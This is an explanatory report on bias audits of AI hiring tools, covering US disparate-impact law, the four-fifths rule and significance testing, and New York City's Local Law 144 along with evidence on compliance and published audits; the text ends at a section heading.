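# Bias audits of AI systems: what the law requires before use, and who checks the audit

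## What a bias audit measures

A bias audit tests whether an AI system's outputs differ between protected groups, and reports the result against a stated measure. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as sex, race, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Many of the examples come from hiring, where employers use software to score résumés and screen applicants. Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain hiring tools without a recent bias audit. The European Union's AI Act includes bias testing in a wider product assessment. Other laws, including those of several US states, don't require an audit but let a court consider one as evidence. Much of the vocabulary and some of the arithmetic come from American employment law and are decades older than the software.

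### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, as when a manager throws out applications from women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, a minimum height for warehouse staff applies to everyone but turns away far more women than men. Whether it is lawful depends on if the job requires tall people.

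Software can discriminate directly or through criteria that look neutral. A model might score a résumé lower because it carries a woman's name, and an auditor can check for that with a counterfactual test, which runs the same résumé twice with only the name changed. A model with no data on anyone's sex might instead score unbroken work histories higher, and so reject more women, because more women take time out to raise children. Swapping names would not reveal this, but comparing outcomes for men and women would.

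The doctrine of disparate impact dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disqualified Black applicants and employees at a higher rate. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. It read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal ban on employment discrimination, to cover the consequences of a practice as well as its motive.

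The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to much of the doctrine, sets out the three steps that a disparate-impact claim now follows. The person suing must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact. The numbers in a bias audit matter mainly at the first step. A bad ratio can help the claimant meet that step, but it does not settle whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

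The law is less clear about what an employer may do after a bad result. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters an exam for promotion, and white candidates outscored the others. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would be liable. An employer therefore takes a legal risk if it responds to a worrying audit by discarding results because of race.

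In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel drew a much broader conclusion from *Ricci*. It argued that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear liability will start hiring by race, and the Constitution forbids the government to push them into it. On this reading, disparate impact is only a way to expose likely intentional discrimination, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends the older doctrine with AI in mind. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, warns that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. If so, evidence of intent will often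 be scarce, and a doctrine that requires a strong inference of intent would miss many of the disparities that software produces.

The opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still face disparate-impact claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring them, according to the National Law Review. However, the Federal Trade Commission has given up such cases, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported. The Supreme Court is to consider the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute, and its ruling could also affect employment cases, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

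### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the system or employer moves forward. For tools that give scores, New York City instead uses the share of a group that scores above the median. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 400 men and 54 of 300 women. The rates are 25% and 18%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.18 ÷ 0.25, or 0.72.

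The usual standard for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) adopted jointly with three other federal bodies. Under the rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for a disparate impact. A ratio of 0.72 falls below that threshold. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, gives a borderline case in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the ratio is exactly 0.8 and the tool does not violate the rule.

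The four-fifths rule is "merely a rule of thumb", in the EEOC's words quoted by Gerchick and colleagues, and not the legal test for discrimination. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap may still amount to adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of minority or female candidates. The rule covers only race, sex and ethnic group, and the Guidelines expressly exclude federal age and disability law.

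The rule's standing is now in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel called the Guidelines unconstitutional, partly because they require an employer whose process shows adverse impact to produce a detailed study of the test's validity. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which writes the rules for federal hiring, then removed all references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* dates that change to 31 July 2026 and predicts little practical effect on private employers. The EEOC also has rescinding the Guidelines on its agenda, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review. Auditors can keep using the rule's arithmetic even if the Guidelines are rescinded.

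### When a gap could be chance

An impact ratio takes no account of how many people stand behind it. Statisticians deal with this by asking how easily chance alone could have produced a gap of the size they see. The standard tool is a number called z, the gap between the two selection rates divided by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that luck would typically produce if both groups really had the same chance of selection:

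z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. For the 400 men and 300 women, the gap is 0.07 and the standard error is about 0.032, so z is about 2.2. The Guidelines set no cut-off, but by convention a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty.

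| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z | How often chance alone would give so large a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 400 | 54 of 300 | 0.72 | 2.2 | about 3 times in 100 |
| 10 of 40 | 9 of 50 | 0.72 | 0.8 | about 42 times in 100 |
| 10,000 of 20,000 | 9,600 of 20,000 | 0.96 | 4.0 | about 6 times in 100,000 |

The small employer has the same ratio as the one with 700 applicants, but its gap could easily be due to chance. That doesn't show that the tool is unbiased, because a test on so few people can miss anything short of gross discrimination. With ten of 40 men selected, the tool would have to select as few as four of 50 women, a ratio of 0.32, before z passed 1.96. When there is too little data, the Guidelines suggest looking at results over a longer period, or from the same procedure used in the same manner in similar circumstances elsewhere.

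The employer with 40,000 applicants passes the four-fifths rule comfortably, yet its gap is almost certainly real. If women had advanced at the same rate as men, 400 more of them would have gone through. Deciding whether a gap of two percentage points matters in practice requires judgement and cannot be done by formula. The z of 4 indicates only how sure one can be that a gap exists. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if an audit reports the ratio without the counts.

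An audit's result also depends on which stage of hiring it covers. Suppose a screening tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, a ratio of 0.70, and interviewers then hire 20% of the men they see and 28% of the women. Overall, 10% of men and 9.8% of women get jobs, a ratio of 0.98. Under the "bottom line" enforcement policy in the Guidelines, federal agencies would usually take no action against this employer, because the whole process shows no adverse impact. An audit of the tool alone would still report 0.70, and the women the tool screened out would not have been interviewed.

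### Equal selection or equal errors

One idea of fairness is that a tool should select people from each group at the same rate. Another is that it should make mistakes equally often for each group, but a tool usually cannot do both.

A tool can have the same error rates for two groups and still produce an impact ratio far below four-fifths. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for welding jobs, and 50 in group A but only 20 in group B can weld to the required standard. The tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups. It therefore selects 45 people from group A (40 qualified and 5 unqualified) and 24 from group B (16 qualified and 8 unqualified). The impact ratio is 24 ÷ 45, or about 0.53.

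The employer could equalize the selection rates by taking 21 more people from group B. Only four able applicants remain in that group, so at least 17 of the 21 would be unable to do the job. The rate of mistaken selections would rise from 10% to at least 31% in group B and stay at 10% in group A. Taking fewer people from group A would also equalize the selection rates, but the employer would then reject more of that group's able welders.

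Better software cannot remove the conflict. If a tool selects a share *t* of able applicants and a share *f* of the others, and a share *q* of a group is able, the group's selection rate is *tq* + *f*(1 − *q*). When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the selection rates match only if *q* is also the same or *t* equals *f*. If *t* equals *f*, the tool selects able and unable applicants at the same rate, so it is useless for choosing between them. Even a perfect tool, which selects every able applicant and nobody else, would produce an impact ratio of 0.4 here.

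An auditor therefore has to pick a measure, and the choice can determine the result. Selection rates are much easier to collect because they require only a count of who applied and who advanced. Error rates require knowing who would have done the job well. Employers seldom learn that about the people they turned away, and for those they hired, the evidence is often a manager's rating, which may itself be biased. Under Title VII, a case begins with a gap in selection rates, and the employer then responds with evidence that the tool measures what the job requires. An audit that stops at the impact ratio covers only the first of these steps.

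### Audits, assessments and certificates

Several other terms are easily confused with "audit". An impact assessment looks ahead at the harms a system might cause. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that an audit should end in a finding, such as pass or fail against set criteria, whereas an impact assessment produces something open-ended, such as a ranked list of risks. In a conformity assessment, a company shows, before sale or use, that a system in one of the EU AI Act's high-risk categories meets the Act's requirements, only some of which concern bias. A certificate is a document in which some body attests that a product or organisation met a standard. It may be based on an audit, but its holder can display it without disclosing any selection rates.

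Passing an audit of the kind Lam and colleagues propose means that a company has met a legal requirement, which may be only to measure bias and publish the figures. New York City's law sets no threshold for the impact ratio, as Gerchick and colleagues note, so a company can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply fully.

Who does the testing matters as much as what they test. A company may audit itself, which is cheap and gives the auditor full access, but the public must then trust the party with the most to lose. It may instead hire an outside firm, whose work Lam and colleagues count as external only if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, such as a rule against selling the same client other services. Otherwise, they class it with self-assessment. A journalist, academic or campaign group may also test the system from outside, unpaid by the company and usually without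 its help. Lam and colleagues would not call this an audit, because the outsider lacks proper access, though they concede that the research literature often does. An outsider who can submit applications and compare the answers is still measuring bias, but with less information.

A hired firm can run the tests itself or review tests that the company has run. Lam and colleagues prefer review because auditors who do their own testing are poorly placed to judge its rigour, though they admit that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. All six list an affiliation with BABL AI, a firm that has carried out audits under the New York law by reviewing companies' tests, so they have experience with the method but are also defending their own practice. Review has an obvious weakness when the company chose the data. Lam and colleagues also use the phrase "regress of mistrust", from the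 auditing scholar Michael Power, to describe how somebody has to check the auditor once people rely on the auditor instead of the company.

### Provider, deployer and the time of the test

A hiring tool usually involves two companies. The provider develops the system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. These terms come from EU law, but the division exists elsewhere too. A provider can inspect the model and may hold data from many customers. A deployer knows who applied for its own jobs and decides how to use the scores. The Uniform Guidelines require the "user" of a selection procedure, which is the deployer, to keep records of the procedure's impact.

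A provider's test cannot establish the impact ratio at a particular deployer, because the ratio can change with the passing score. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a scored assessment, and 60 men and 54 women score above 60, while 20 men and 12 women score above 80. An employer with many vacancies that selects everyone who scores above 60 gets an impact ratio of 0.9, while one with few vacancies that selects only those who score above 80 gets 0.6.

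Testing before first use relies on data from past applicants, another employer's records or invented cases. At that stage the tool has not yet rejected anyone, and the company can still decide not to use it. Monitoring after that uses the tool's decisions about actual applicants, and can pick up changes that no earlier test could have covered, such as a software update, a new cut-off score or a recruiting campaign that alters who applies. By then, however, the tool has already turned people away, and a small employer may wait years for enough applicants to distinguish a real gap between groups from chance.

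## New York City's Local Law 144: what the law requires

A bill on automated hiring tools came before New York City's council in February 2020 and became Local Law 144 in December 2021. The law is short and leaves most of the detail to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces it. The department published draft rules in September and December 2022 and the final rule in April 2023, and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The final rule determines most of what an audit must contain and, more importantly, which tools need one.

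### Before an employer may use the tool

New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) prohibits employers and employment agencies from screening people for a job or promotion with an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of the tool within the year before its use. The employer or agency is responsible for meeting this requirement, not the tool's vendor, though a vendor may commission an audit and share it with customers.

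Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Black women. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, each group's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio, and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know. It must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. Neither the law nor the rule requires anyone to send the audit to the city.

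At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, objected to the wait in a comment on the first draft of the rule, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022). It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year and feared delays in hiring nurses. DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), largely removes that problem by letting an employer post one general notice on its website and, ten business days later, use the tool for any vacancy, including new ones. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or a disability accommodation, but the rule doesn't require the employer to offer an alternative process.

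A first violation, and any other on the same day, costs at most $500. Each later violation costs between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so thirty days without an audit would cost at most $44,000. Missing notices could cost far more, because the law treats failure to notify "a candidate or an employee" as a separate violation. That suggests one fine per person, which for 10,000 applicants could mean $5 million or more. However, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that one auditor found it unclear whether fines apply per candidate or per audit. Few employers seem to have worried about the fines. *Null Compliance* (2024) found posted audits at only 18 of 391 employers. The state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026),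 but WilmerHale expects a tougher approach under the department's current commissioner (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026).

### No pass mark

The law sets no minimum impact ratio and, as the department's guidance confirms, requires no specific action after a bad result. In one of the rule's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Only 3 of 12 Asian women (25%) score above the median, against 75% of the highest-scoring groups, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with these figures could post them and keep using the tool, but it would still risk a discrimination claim because Local Law 144 leaves the right to sue intact. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that New York State's amended human rights law addresses disparate impact directly.

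The required audit omits age and disability because the law borrows its categories from a federal form on which employers report their workforce by sex, race and ethnicity. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, by the New York research institute Data & Society, argued that these categories should be the minimum an audit covers. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, cautioned in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) that applicants may not want to disclose a disability or their religion. This is a real obstacle to including disability but less of one for age, which an employer could ask about on the same voluntary form as race.

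The audit also does not test whether the tool is good at picking staff. Liz O'Sullivan of Parity, an audit firm, pointed out in DCWP's first consultation that a useless tool can look perfectly fair.

### Which tools count

The law defines an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, that issues "simplified output" and that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Simplified output is a score, label, ranking or recommendation, such as a mark out of 100 for a résumé. Software that only transcribes an interview doesn't produce simplified output.

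The rule also limits the law to tools for which a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and their relative importance. If a manager writes a formula that deducts ten points for each year out of work, it needs no audit, even though it may disadvantage women. The wording seems to cover ordinary statistical regression, since a computer sets the weights there too, although Groves and colleagues say it confines the law to deep learning. They are right that hand-set weights fall outside the law, even if someone chose them to discriminate.

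"Substantially assist or replace" matters more in practice. The rule narrows it to three situations:

- The employer relies solely on the simplified output.
- The employer considers several criteria and gives the output more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a human decision.

The second situation depends on the score's weight relative to each other criterion. A score that makes up 30% of a decision qualifies if no other criterion exceeds 25%, but one that makes up half does not qualify if an interview makes up the other half.

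Few employers write such weights down, which leaves room to argue about whether the law covers a tool. In its comment to DCWP, the audit firm BABL AI described a typical product that shows recruiters a score beside a candidate's profile and other information. The employer can then say that the score is not the only factor, does not get the most weight, and never overrules a recruiter. On that reasoning, the employer needs no audit. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted that employers would describe any use of a tool as part of a "holistic inquiry", and that regulators would struggle to prove otherwise.

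The employer's argument is less convincing when nobody reads the low-ranked applications. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter opens the top 50. The recruiter may weigh many factors in choosing among those 50, but the ranking alone eliminated the other 950. That looks like sole reliance, and the department's guidance says that screening at any stage of hiring counts. But the employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision, as Groves and colleagues observe. Two companies can use the same model, whether a résumé scorer or a general-purpose language model, and reach opposite conclusions. If a careers page shows no audit, the employer may have no tool, have an exempt one, or be breaking the law.

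Under the guidance, the law does not cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific position. If such software overlooks older women, for example, they will not appear in any audit.

### Who may act as auditor

The law requires an "independent auditor" but does not define the term. The first draft of the rule accepted anyone who was not involved in using or developing the tool. Mike Fetzer, a commenter, noticed that this would have let a vendor's employees audit their colleagues' product. The final rule excludes anyone who has ever helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. It also excludes anyone who, at any point during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

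The ban on employing the auditor applies only during the audit, so someone who left the vendor's accounts department a week before it began could qualify. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group, objected that an auditor need only be "capable of" impartial judgement. It asked the department to require auditors to exercise that judgement, but the department kept its own wording. There is no licence for auditors and no approved list.

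The rule also doesn't specifically address whether auditors may sell the client other services, which Lam and colleagues would forbid. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked in or around these audits and found them divided. Some advised clients on reducing the gaps they had measured, while others thought an auditor should only assess the tool. Two pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars US financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Groves and colleagues also learned that some employers had given early audits to another department of the same company and called it independent. The final rule clearly forbids that, but no one has to file an audit with the city, so the city may never see who signed it.

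### Whose applicants the audit covers

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed actual applicants. These can come from one employer or from a pool of employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on pooled records only if it has added its own or has never used the tool. The auditor may use test data, meaning any other data, only when there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit. The summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and where the data came from.

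An employer using a tool for the first time can rely on other companies' records or on test data. An employer with three years of adequate records can use them alone or pool them with other companies' records, but cannot use test data instead. The department has set no standard for test data and no threshold for statistical significance, so the auditor decides both.

Pooling data helps employers that have too few applicants to tell bias from chance. ADP, a payroll and personnel company, also welcomed it because separate audits of the same tool would burden small businesses. But pooled data can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose a large employer selects 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, and a small one selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The small employer selects women at 0.4 times the rate of men, but both employers may publish the pooled ratio of about 0.95.

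The members of a pool do not have to hire for the same kind of job. O'Sullivan warned that a tool might treat nurses fairly and engineers badly, and that a combined figure could hide this. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study, which found that tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rule also leaves open whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole process around it, so it is unclear whose decisions the data should reflect. This matters because recruiters' decisions can offset the tool's bias.

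Many employers don't know their applicants' race or sex, and the department forbids auditors to infer either. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that people still guess from names, and one described a client that assumed half its applicants were women. Vendors often hold the data but have no duties under the law, and non-disclosure agreements kept some auditors from getting it. One auditor said that even with full access, anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that gave "stellar results".

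An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the rule's example of a résumé screener, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.789 for Native American women, who are 17 of 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could omit it. Omitting it would be reasonable, because the tool selected seven of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to about 0.9. But the exemption depends on a group's share of the data, so in a pool of a million applicants it could cover a group of nearly 20,000, which is large enough for a reliable figure. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists demographic inclusiveness among the problems that arose in building software for these audits. The summary must still give the omitted group's size and selection rate, so a reader willing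 to do the arithmetic can work out the ratio.

### Scores and the median

Many tools score applicants and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these tools, the rule replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. In effect, the auditor treats the top half of applicants as selected.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. An audit that follows the rule publishes a perfect impact ratio of 1.0. But the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 16 men and 4 women. At that cut-off the selection rates are 16% and 4%, and the ratio is 0.25. Chance alone would produce so large a gap only about five times in 1,000.

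Scores that follow an ordinary bell curve can produce a milder version of the same problem. If equal numbers of men and women apply, and women average a fifth of a standard deviation lower with the same spread, the ratio is 0.85 when the cutoff is the median but 0.66 when only the top 5% are selected. Popular employers often select from the top of the list, and NYU Langone, for example, had about 29 applications for every post.

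Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who worked at the London AI governance company Holistic AI, make the general case against the measure in *Local Law 144* (2023). In one of their examples, two groups have bell-shaped score distributions centred on 50, but one has a standard deviation of 6 and the other 14. The groups have the same median, so New York's ratio is 1, even though about 16% of the wider group and only 1% of the narrower group score above 64. The first draft of the rule, which compared average scores, would also have missed this difference.

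Their remedy is to look at every possible cut-off. Let R(p) be a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects the lowest-scoring share p of all applicants. New York's measure is R(0.5). Filippi and colleagues propose two others:

AucDI = ∫₀¹ R(p) π(p) dp

PfDI = ∫₀¹ 1[R(p) ≥ 0.8] π(p) dp

The weight π(p) expresses how likely the employer is to reject that share, and the bracketed term equals 1 when the ratio is at least 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Filippi and colleagues treat every share as equally likely, so AucDI is the average impact ratio across all cut-offs, and PfDI is the proportion of cut-offs at which the group passes the four-fifths rule. They suggest treating a value below 0.8 on either measure as a sign of bias.

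They also tried the measures on 77,460 real candidates, whom ten models at a recruitment company had scored from 0 to 100. The company's cut-off was 50. Checking sex and ethnicity for each model gave 20 comparisons, and in 16 of them the same groups fell below 0.8 at the median and at the cut-off. In three, a ratio was below 0.8 only at the cut-off, and in one, only at the median. One of the three differences was trivial (0.79 at the cut-off against 0.80 at the median). The other two concerned candidates of two or more ethnicities, whose ratios were 0.75 and 0.78 at the cut-off but 0.85 and 0.88 at the median.

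So the median measure failed only occasionally on this data. But a cut-off in the middle of the scale is a mild test, and the gap could be wider at a company that interviews only the top few candidates. AucDI also missed the two clearer cases, at 0.83 and 0.84, while PfDI caught both. Filippi and colleagues recommend using several measures, and concede that an auditor who knows the employer's cut-off should measure the ratio there. Auditors may add that figure because the rule sets only a minimum.

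Tied scores can make the official impact ratio impossible to calculate. If a tool gives 60% of applicants its top mark, that mark is the median, nobody scores above it, and the ratio is zero divided by zero. Filippi and colleagues avoid this by counting scores at or above the median, but under the rule only scores above the median count.

### The fight over the rule

The department changed several of these provisions between drafts, usually after somebody had objected.

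| Provision | September 2022 | December 2022 | Final rule, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Anyone not involved in using or developing the tool | Nobody with a job or financial interest at the employer or vendor | As in December |
| Third situation for an AEDT | Output overrules or modifies other conclusions | Output overrules them | As in December |
| Measure for scores | Average score | Share above the median | As in December |
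| Groups below 2% of the data | No exemption | No exemption | Auditor may omit the impact ratio |

Groves and colleagues analysed 46 comments submitted in January 2023 on the second draft. The commenters included 13 civil society organisations, seven developers, six employment law firms, four audit firms and three employment platforms, but hardly any labour unions. Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves.

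Employers and vendors mostly argued that the rule was too broad and too costly. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted to keep only the first of the three situations, which would have exempted any employer that considered anything besides the score. It also asked the department to replace the published selection rates and ratios with "a statement on adverse impact". Both the Chamber and ADP wanted to let companies use their own staff as auditors. ADP said that insiders understand the systems best, and the Chamber said that outside auditors had no common standards or certification. The Chamber was right that standards were missing, but that is a reason to write them, and a company's own staff would have lacked them too. A commenter on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) who signed as Tim complained instead that nobody audits the recruiter who glances at a CV for ten seconds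 and rejects it on instinct.

Civil society groups thought the rule far too narrow. Many wanted to delete the "substantially assist" test because it let employers declare themselves exempt. Data & Society argued that software usually sorts candidates before a human makes the final choice, so a rule aimed at tools that dominate the decision would not cover most of the market. The groups disagreed on whether to amend or repeal the law. One local coalition opposed the law because it covered hiring but not software used to assign work or discipline staff.

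Audit firms, which would gain business from independent audits, supported them and said they would make the results more trustworthy. BABL AI asked the department to drop its narrow reading of "substantially assist", but the department kept it. BABL AI also asked that summaries for scoring tools state the number of applicants, and the final rule requires this.

Business groups thus kept the narrow definition but lost on in-house auditors and on publishing the figures. The phrase "substantially assist" was already in the 2021 law, and the three situations were in the first draft. These documents seem to contradict the paper by Groves and colleagues, which describes the phrase as a last-minute addition and in which several interviewees blamed lobbying for the definition. The late change removed "or modify" from the third situation. Under the first draft, a score that led a recruiter to revise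 an opinion without reversing it could have brought the tool within the law.

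## New York City's Local Law 144: what the published audits and enforcement show

Few employers have published the audits that Local Law 144 requires, and the city seems never to have publicly fined anyone for breaking the law. Two groups of researchers have collected the published audits. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, has examined how DCWP, the city department in charge, enforced the law in its first two years.

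### The search for audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and candidate notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The research team chose the employers at random from a list consisting mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates. Acting like a diligent job applicant, each student spent up to 30 minutes searching an employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The team then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what it had missed.

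| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not listing jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Some employers had posted duplicate reports on the same vendor's tool, so the 18 postings contained 13 different reports. Gerchick and colleagues use the figure of 13 in their account of the study.

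The students could have missed some documents. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants, and the emails turned up two audits the students had not found. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and employers in other sectors may behave differently. But an audit that a trained student cannot find in half an hour is of little use to an applicant. Students clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for each audit and often ran out of time.

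The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation, because they do not know whether the law applies. They list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice. The employer may:

- use no AEDT
- use one without having heard of the law
- have decided that its tool falls outside the legal definition
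- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit and be keeping it private
- have notified applicants by email or post
- have put the documents somewhere hard to find

Some cases of null compliance are lawful and others are not. The term describes what the public knows about an employer, not a legal status between compliance and violation. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply, but they can't work out what share of covered employers comply.

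Many employers seem to think the law does not cover them. Of the 26 that answered the team's emails, 23 said it did not apply. Another employer had posted an audit under a long disclaimer that its tool was not an AEDT, so the 18 that published audits may include companies that had no duty to do so.

### Why an employer might not publish

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that the Cornell team examined were below 0.8. But according to *Null Compliance*, auditors told Groves and colleagues in interviews that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit.

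If employers with bad results keep them private, the published ratios make hiring tools look fairer than they are. The evidence that they do this is suggestive but thin. The researchers found one employer that had taken down its audit before the study began, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have removed the audit because it stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

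Employers have reason to be cautious, because a low ratio on a careers page gives a rejected applicant evidence for the first step of a disparate-impact claim. No safe harbour protects an employer that publishes the ratio because the city requires it. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day for 365 days) and argues that a discrimination case could cost far more.

The example it cites doesn't support that comparison very well. In 2023 the company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal suit over software that automatically screened out older applicants, which is less than the maximum fine. But the maximum fine matters little if the city rarely or never collects it. An employer's lawyer could reasonably advise that not publishing risks less money than publishing, even though it may be unlawful. The federal government has since retreated from disparate-impact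 cases, which lowers the risk of publishing somewhat but doesn't remove it.

Other employers have avoided the problem by giving up the tools. One told the Cornell team that it used AEDTs elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers had moved away from the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. This reduces bias from software, but overall discrimination could rise or fall, depending on how fairly recruiters choose without it. Applicants cannot compare recruiters with the software, because no one has to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

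### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. These covered 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job type within a report separately. All of them concerned hiring, and none dealt only with promotion. Three auditors, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports.

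Although the law requires a yearly audit, the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have dropped the tool, hidden the new audit or never commissioned one. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. Several employers or auditors had posted the new report at the old web address, so the earlier one was lost unless somebody had saved a copy.

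Much of the basic information was missing or wrong. In 86% of audits, the researchers could not identify the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose. They could not identify the job in 62% of audits, though the law does not explicitly require employers to disclose it. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied.

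Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make clear which they used. At least one auditor produced test data by generating applicants' scores at random, so the audit did not measure the hiring tool. If an auditor draws random scores for 1,000 invented men and 1,000 invented women, about half of each group will score above the median, and the impact ratio will exceed 0.9 about 98 times in 100, however biased the tool is. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

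When audits pooled historical data from several employers, readers often could not tell how many of an employer's own applicants were covered, if any. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to contain results from the same underlying analyses, which pooling might explain.

### How often the ratios were low

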